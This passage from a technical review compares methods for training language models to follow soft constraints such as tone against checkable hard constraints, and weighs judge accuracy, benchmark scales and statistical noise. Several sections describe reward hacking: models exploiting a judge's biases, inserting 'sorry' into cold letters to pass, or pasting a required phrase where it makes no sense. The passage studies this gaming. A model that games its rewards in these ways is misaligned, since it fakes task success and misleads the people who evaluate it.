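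*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) removes the judge from training. The model learns to respond without the rubric as it would with the rubric in view. Across four base models and two domains, the method was competitive with GRPO, which did better only with a more expensive judge. But the method produces no compliance labels, so it can't replace a judge for filtering a dataset.

### Agreement with the teacher or with people

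Zeng and colleagues report that TinyJudge improves reward precision by 12 percentage points over Qwen3-32B. The reference labels came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the teacher model for TinyJudge's specialists, so the test measures how closely they agree with Gemini. If Gemini passes cold letters that contain the word "sorry", a specialist that makes the same mistake is marked correct, while Qwen3-32B is marked wrong for correctly failing them.

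The 12-point lead in precision also comes from the 4B specialists, which scored 0.913 against Qwen3-32B's 0.795. The 0.6B specialists from the main experiment scored 0.852, about six points ahead of Qwen3-32B.

The specialists' agreement with Gemini 3 Pro is weak evidence of how well they agree with people. In Zeng and colleagues' earlier test with human labels, 88.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's passes were correct when it judged soft constraints one at a time. Suppose the same share holds for the passes on which Gemini 3 Pro and the 0.6B specialists agree, which make up 85.2% of the specialists' passes. Then roughly 76% of the specialists' passes (0.852 × 0.887) would be both shared with Gemini and correct. Gemini would have failed the remaining 15%, and people might agree with either model on those. The specialists' precision against human labels could therefore be anywhere between 76% and 90%.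 Qwen3-32B, the judge they replaced, had a precision of 83.5% in the human-labeled test, so the specialists could be better or worse.

The benchmark gains, especially those measured by programs, are better evidence for the specialists because they don't depend on Gemini's judgments. They show that the specialists' verdicts are useful in training, but not that a specialist's "yes" for warmth matches what a reader would say.

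Of the four projects, only IF-Critic and AdvancedIF tested their trained judges against human labels. The evidence for IF-Verifier-7B and the TinyJudge specialists is the performance of models trained with them and, for TinyJudge, agreement with the teacher. The lack of human comparison matters most for soft constraints. Members of Xie's team checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by importance. They disagreed mostly on softer criteria such as clarity and completeness. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have the same weakness.

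### When a new kind of constraint appears

Suppose the shop starts writing to customers in French but wants product names left in English. Zeng and colleagues class this as a language constraint, which none of their three specialists covers. They acknowledge that each new type requires another judge and new labels from the teacher. The other three judges accept any constraint written as text, so the shop could use them for this one, but they might be less accurate on a kind of constraint that was rare in their training data.

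Xie and colleagues found that their probes did worse on models and subjects they hadn't seen in training. On responses from two unseen models, macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. They warn that dialogue and long-form instruction following may need new training labels and tests.

Retraining a probe is cheap, however. The one used for reinforcement learning needed 500 labeled responses, which cost about $2.43. In a separate test, 100 questions with two answers each were enough for a macro-F1 of 0.805. That is about 1,500 verdicts, few enough for people to provide. The shop's staff could label a few hundred letters and train a judge on their own idea of warmth, although judging tone may take more examples than judging science.

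## Whether soft-constraint data helps beyond checkable constraints

A developer who trains only on hard constraints doesn't need a judge, because programs can compute every reward. This training is cheaper and might also improve tone, since a model that learns to attend to a word limit in its instructions may also attend to "keep the tone warm". Soft-constraint data is therefore worth paying for only if it improves results further. Two teams tested whether it does, using the same dataset, VerInstruct, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

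### Two experiments on one dataset

Peng and colleagues started from Tülu 3 SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no later training, and varied which constraints earned a reward. The third column shows third-turn scores on Multi-IF, which tests hard constraints over three turns of conversation in eight languages.

| Rewarded constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
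|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Hard only, checked by programs | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Soft only, judged by QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Both, all judged by QwQ-32B | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Both, programs and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Both, programs and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Rewarding only hard constraints lowered the CFBench score from 63 to 59, while the full method raised it to 72. Peng and colleagues conclude that rewarding only what code can check is a poor way to teach instruction following.

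Rewarding only soft constraints also raised IFEval scores slightly more than rewarding only hard ones, although all of IFEval's constraints are hard. This may be partly because VerInstruct counts format requirements as soft, and IFEval tests format. The hard-only reward was also based on few constraints, since an average VerInstruct instruction has only about 1.4 hard ones.

The last row is also surprising because Qwen2.5-72B found violations far less reliably than QwQ-32B in IF-RewardBench, yet using it instead as the training judge lowered the CFBench score by only one point. Either the gain doesn't depend much on accurate labels, or the CFBench grader used in this study, GPT-4o, doesn't detect the difference.

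Zeng and colleagues divided VerInstruct into hard-only and soft-only data and trained four models on each part and on the original mixture. Qwen3-32B judged the soft constraints. The table gives each model's average over five benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Hard-only data | Soft-only data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
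| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on only hard constraints beat training on only soft constraints for all four models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that using a language model to judge soft constraints doesn't make the trained model better at following instructions in general, and may do harm. Their scores don't support their further claim that hard constraints alone consistently beat a mix of both, including on CFBench. Mixed data scored slightly higher on the five-benchmark average for two of the four models. On CFBench, it scored two points higher for Qwen2.5-7B and three points higher for Llama, and tied for the other two.

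The average also favors hard-only data by its makeup, because three of the five benchmarks test only hard constraints. Averaging over the four models instead separates the two kinds of benchmark:

| Training data | Three hard-only benchmarks | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 63.0 | 43.3 |
| Hard only | 58.6 | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Soft only | 55.8 | 66.1 | 45.8 |
| Mixed | 58.0 | 66.3 | 48.3 |

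Training on soft constraints alone does worse mostly on the benchmarks that test only hard constraints. On FollowBench, soft-only, hard-only and mixed data did about equally well, and hard-only and mixed data never differed by more than 0.13 points for any model. Hard-constraint data alone produced nearly all of the improvement on the two benchmarks that include soft constraints. Adding soft-constraint data raised CFBench scores by at most about a point.

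### Why the results differ

"Hard-only" means different things in the two studies. Peng and colleagues kept the soft constraints in the prompts but stopped rewarding them. Suppose the parcel request asks for a warm letter under 120 words, but the reward depends only on the word limit. The reply "Your parcel is at customs. We will refund your postage." earns the full reward, and the model learns that it can ignore the request for warmth. Zeng and colleagues trained on hard-only data, so their model should have had no soft constraints to ignore, but they don't describe how they separated hard and soft constraints within a single instruction.

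This would explain why the CFBench score fell in one study and rose in the other. Peng and colleagues could test it by deleting the soft constraints from the prompts and repeating the hard-only run. If the score then rose above 63, the unrewarded constraints probably caused the drop.

The base models differ as well. Tülu 3 SFT had more to learn than Zeng and colleagues' models, which had already been trained extensively to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues' second model, a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, rose only from 66 to 68 on CFBench with the full method. The finished Tülu 3, trained from Tülu 3 SFT with about 271,000 preference pairs and hard-only reinforcement learning, scores 72, the same as the model Peng and colleagues trained from that starting point. So a model can reach that score without rewards for soft constraints, though the preference pairs may have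 taught it something about tone.

The choice of judge alone does not explain why the two groups' results differ. Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mixed data with three other judges, including QwQ-32B, which worked so well for Peng and colleagues. All three runs scored 48 or 49 on CFBench, no better than the 49 from hard-only data.

Finally, the two sets of CFBench scores can't be on the same scale. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74 in Peng and colleagues' table and 44 in Zeng and colleagues'. It scores 47 in Ren and colleagues' paper on SEIF, the method in which one model writes ever harder instructions for another. Ren and colleagues also tested Peng and colleagues' trained model and got 41 on CFBench, compared with the 72 Peng and colleagues reported, although the two papers' IFEval scores for that model match exactly.

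A more lenient grader or a different scoring rule could produce such a gap. In the step-by-step study, Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B met 70% of CFBench's individual constraints but met every constraint in only 30% of instructions. Peng and colleagues label their figure as the stricter score, but its size looks more like the looser one. Their 13-point gap between the hard-only reward and the full method is large on either scale, but it isn't comparable with the two or three points in the other study.

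### Which soft constraints carry over

The soft constraints in VerInstruct cover much more than tone. Zeng and colleagues sorted them into seven categories and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each category separately. The model scored 44 on CFBench before training and 47 after training on all the soft data.

| Category | Example of a constraint | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Write as a weary film-noir detective | 50 |
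| Structure | Have the last paragraph answer the first | 50 |
| Semantic | Explain with a metaphor about pruning a bonsai | 49 |
| Language | Write in Chinese but keep English technical terms | 47 |
| Layout | Use three paragraphs of equal length | 46 |
| Spatial | End with a specific closing statement | 46 |
| Linguistic | Keep every sentence to 15 words or fewer | 45 |

Training on style data alone worked better than training on all the soft data combined, and scored one point higher than training on hard constraints alone. Style has the fewest constraints of the seven categories (15,343), and linguistic, which did worst, has the most (36,162), so the amount of data doesn't explain the result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that style, structure and semantic constraints teach more fundamental patterns, but they say the reasons need further study.

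A simpler explanation is that the judge is worse at the other categories. A program could count the words in each sentence exactly, but language models often miscount, so using a judge for such constraints makes the rewards needlessly noisy. If this explanation is right, the weak result for "all soft data" comes partly from sorting constraints badly and is weaker evidence about tone.

But the differences are small, and picking the best of seven runs exaggerates the winner's lead. The same caution applies to the model trained with the three specialist judges, which scored 54 on CFBench, five points higher than with hard-only data. Zeng and colleagues also used that model's checkpoint from step 400, whereas the reward curves for the pilot runs end soon after step 125, so longer training may explain some of the gain.

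### Higher rewards, lower scores

In Zeng and colleagues' pilot, the soft-only run earned clearly higher rewards during training than the hard-only run but did worse on the benchmarks. They conclude that the model was exploiting the judge's biases instead of learning to follow constraints.

That may be right, but the curves alone don't show it. The two runs earned rewards for different constraints from different graders, and a lenient judge gives high rewards from the first step, before the model could have learned to exploit it. Peng and colleagues also saw higher and faster-growing rewards when only the judge graded, and they too suspected the model might be exploiting it. Yet their soft-only run had the best CFBench score.

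All four of Zeng and colleagues' models improved on IFEval after soft-only training, by between 0.6 and 5.4 points. A model can't raise its IFEval score by appealing to a judge's biases, so the models did learn more than how to please the judge. To find out how much of the reward was undeserved, the researchers could ask people to grade responses from several points in training. If the judge's scores kept rising while people's stayed flat, the model would be exploiting the judge.

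### Checklist training by type of constraint

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests its checklists with a judge alone, programs alone, and both together. The table shows the share of FollowBench instructions on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint.

| Source of preferences | Style | Situation | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
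| Programs only | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 62.7 |
| Judge only | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 68.7 |
| Programs and judge | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 64.0 |
| ArmoRM | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 97.3 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 83.3 |

The style score rose from 87.3 to 90.7 with the full method, and by the same amount when only programs chose the preferred responses. Programs can't assess style, so the improvement must have come indirectly. Viswanathan and colleagues speculate that checklists teach a model to attend to the whole instruction. If so, training on required keywords could also help a model follow an instruction such as "in the manner of Shakespeare". The reward model ArmoRM, which doesn't score constraints separately, produced more than half of that gain.

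Content constraints, which narrow an open-ended question, improved most with the full method, from 60.0 to 66.4. One example asks how economic data might affect a decision on interest rates and requires the answer to consider inflation. Programs alone left the content score almost unchanged, and the judge alone lowered it by nearly five points. The two may help when combined because each corrects the other's mistakes, as Viswanathan and colleagues argue. The gain could also be due to chance, since the percentages appear to come from a set of 125 content instructions, which would make it a gain of eight instructions.

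The format column also runs against expectations, since format is the most checkable category and the judge helped there more than the programs did.

Using ArmoRM, which needs no labels for individual constraints, raised the share of INFOBENCH requirements met from 78.1% to 83.5%, almost as much as using checklists did. Using the checklist project's own judge to give one overall score lowered the share to 76.1%. Compliance with soft constraints can therefore improve a good deal without compliance labels, if the overall judgments are good enough.

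### Gains without a hard-only comparison

Most studies of soft-constraint training mix soft and checkable constraints and compare the result only with the untrained model or with other mixed methods. The step-by-step study and SEIF do this, as does *Instructions are all you need* (2025), which trains a small classifier to judge soft constraints without outside labels. Its training examples rest on the assumption that a response written with a constraint in view complies better than one written without it.

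The table shows how many points each method gained. The last row is Zeng and colleagues' hard-only run.

| Training | Base model | IFEval | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Llama 3 8B | +4.2 | +2.9 | +3 |
| *Instructions are all you need* | Qwen2.5-7B | +5.0 | +2.4 | +5 |
| SEIF | Qwen2.5-7B | +4.7 | +3.9 | +4 |
| Hard-only data | Qwen2.5-7B | +8.3 | +7.6 | +5 |

The studies differ in their graders, scoring rules and amounts of training, so the rows can be compared only roughly. Still, mixed data produced no larger gains than hard constraints alone, even on the two benchmarks that test soft constraints. So none of these mixed-data results shows that the soft-constraint data was necessary.

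The step-by-step study also reports results for FollowBench's soft constraints alone, where the share of instructions with every constraint met rose by 1.9 points for Llama 3 8B, 2.1 for a Mistral model and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. The score for the style category rose by 6 points. Llama's gain on IFEval was more than twice its gain on the soft subset, which is odd for a method designed around soft constraints. The judge's choice of responses seemed to matter. Llama's FollowBench score fell from 51.7 to 51.0 when Ren and colleagues fine-tuned it on the newest response each time, but rose to 52.3 when they used the responses the judge preferred.

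He and colleagues report a larger gain with rubrics. Their method raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points, from 51.4 to 58.1. The largest improvement was in following system prompts, from 42.4 to 51.5. The IFEval score barely moved, from 89.9 to 90.0, but it had little room to rise, so this doesn't show that the model learned only soft constraints. AdvancedIF's rubrics also cover length, spelling and format, so the 6.7-point gain could include better compliance with many hard constraints that are more difficult than IFEval's.

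Surge AI, the vendor that supplied AdvancedIF's rubrics and so has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work, trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 single-message prompts. Each prompt had 10 to 40 criteria, and a language model judged whether responses met each one. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and by 10.1 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations. The model had not been trained on either benchmark.

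One of Surge AI's examples is a kitchen schedule that mustn't assign pork to anyone with a religious dietary restriction. This is a soft constraint because a judge has to understand the text to check it, but it tests reasoning rather than tone. Surge AI labels every criterion as objective or subjective, but for its held-out prompts it reports a single pass rate for all criteria, which rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Separate results for the subjective criteria would help to answer the question about tone.

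### Training on hard constraints alone

IF-RLVR, a training method that Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, shows how well a model can follow instructions after training on constraints that code can check. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes its data as 95,373 prompts, each with one to five such constraints. Zeng and colleagues quote IF-RLVR's scores for a model with the same base as their own 7B model. It scored 87.8 on IFEval, compared with 82.8 for their specialist judges. On IFBench, which tests 58 kinds of hard constraint chosen to be unfamiliar, it scored 53.7, compared with their 35.0.

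The comparison between IF-RLVR and VerInstruct suggests that a developer who cares only about hard constraints should spend the budget on more of them. It doesn't show that soft data does harm, because IF-RLVR uses far more data and a wider range of hard constraints. Zeng and colleagues give no FollowBench or CFBench score for IF-RLVR, so their results don't show how its training affects tone.

Work on hard constraints often leaves soft constraints untested. *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026) excludes them because unreliable judges would interfere with the evaluation, and it tests its models only on IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF. A model could therefore become curt or stilted without any effect on its scores. Checking constraints with a program doesn't rule out gaming either. A model can earn the reward for including "we will refund your postage" by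 pasting the phrase where it makes no sense.

Goldstein and colleagues use a better control in *LIFT*. They train one model on hard constraints about wording and another on prompts with the same format and style of constraint but a reward that also covers content. A similar pair of runs for tone would use the same letters and hard constraints and change only whether the reward includes warmth.

A developer can also train on the two kinds of constraint in separate stages instead of mixing them or dropping one. *STAIF* trains on soft constraints first, using preference pairs, and then on hard constraints, using reinforcement learning with programs that check the responses. About 47% of its constraints are soft. No judge scores responses in the second stage, so the model can't learn to exploit one then. That stage could still undo some of the first stage's training, as in the hard-only run of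 Peng and colleagues, if its prompts ask for a tone that is no longer rewarded.

### When judges grade both the training and the test

In the step-by-step study, GPT-4o chose the better responses for training and GPT-4 graded the CFBench responses. An error shared by both models would make the evaluation circular. For example, if both count a polite opening as warmth, the trained model learns to write polite openings, and its score rises even though its responses are no warmer.

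A judge's errors can also make a real gain look smaller. If v is the share of responses that violate a constraint, c the share of violations the judge catches and w the share of compliant responses it wrongly fails, then

pass rate = (1 − v)(1 − w) + v(1 − c)

The shop's judge described earlier catches half of the cold letters and wrongly fails 5% of the warm ones. If training raises the share of warm letters from 60% to 70%, the pass rate rises from 77% to 81.5%, so a gain of ten points is measured as 4.5. If training instead leaves the share of warm letters at 60% but teaches the model to put "sorry" in the cold ones, the judge might catch only 30% of them. The pass rate would then rise from 77% to 85%, which makes this training appear more effective than the training that produced more warm letters.

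This matters most when researchers compare soft-constraint training with hard-only training. A model trained only on constraints that programs check hasn't learned a judge's preferences, so it is at a disadvantage on a benchmark that uses a similar judge. Mixed data may have had this advantage in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, but it still gained very little over hard-only data.

Testing with a different judge, as Peng et al. and He et al. did, reduces the problem but leaves any bias the two judges share. Only human grading of the results fully solves the problem.

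SEIF provides one such test, in which people compared the trained and untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to VerInstruct instructions without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 62.8% of the time and the untrained one 19.7%, with ties in the rest. They were told to look first at the share of constraints each response met, and most of VerInstruct's constraints are soft. During training, the judge was a copy of the model, and its verdicts matched people's only 73% to 74% of the time. Evidently, training with a mediocre judge can still produce improvements that people notice.

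However, the raters compared whole responses, and the training data included hard constraints, so they might have preferred a letter for its correct length as much as for its tone. SEIF also beat two other training methods, with 56.5% and 53.5% of the preferences, but neither method trained on hard constraints alone. A human comparison between a model trained on hard constraints and one trained on both hard and soft constraints would be much more informative.

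### Little room to improve, and a lot of noise

Checklist training raised the share of FollowBench's style instructions on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint from 87.3% to 90.7%. These percentages fit a set of 150 instructions, which would make the gain five more successes. GPT-4 scored 97.3%, so the model had only ten points to gain before matching it. The benchmark is too easy to show whether soft-constraint data helps with harder requests, such as a sarcastic letter that stays within a shop's rules or an apology to a grieving customer.

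FollowBench as a whole may no longer distinguish between strong models. In SEIF's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 (released in 2026) met every constraint on 68.9% of FollowBench's instructions, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o (2024). On CFBench, the newer model scored higher, 71 to 65.

Many of the differences in this debate are also within the range of chance. When two models answer the same n instructions and only one of them succeeds on a share d of these, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is roughly

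margin = 1.96 × √(d ÷ n)

On CFBench, with 1,000 instructions and d at 20%, the margin is 2.8 points. The two-point lead of mixed over hard-only data for Qwen2.5-7B is within that margin. The three-point difference before and after checklist training, measured on all of FollowBench's style instructions, is also within its margin, which is about five points if d is 10%. The 13-point gap in Peng and colleagues' experiment is far outside the 2.8-point margin, and the five-point gain from hard-only data is also outside it. With d at 20%, measuring a one-point difference to within one point would take about 7,700 instructions.

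The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test instructions. Randomness in training and small changes in the recipe also affect scores. When Ren and colleagues changed only the number of passes over the data in SEIF's three rounds, the CFBench score varied between 48 and 51. That range is as wide as the largest gap between mixed and hard-only data in Zeng and colleagues' four comparisons. To detect a small benefit from soft-constraint data, a team would have to repeat each training run several times and test on more instructions.
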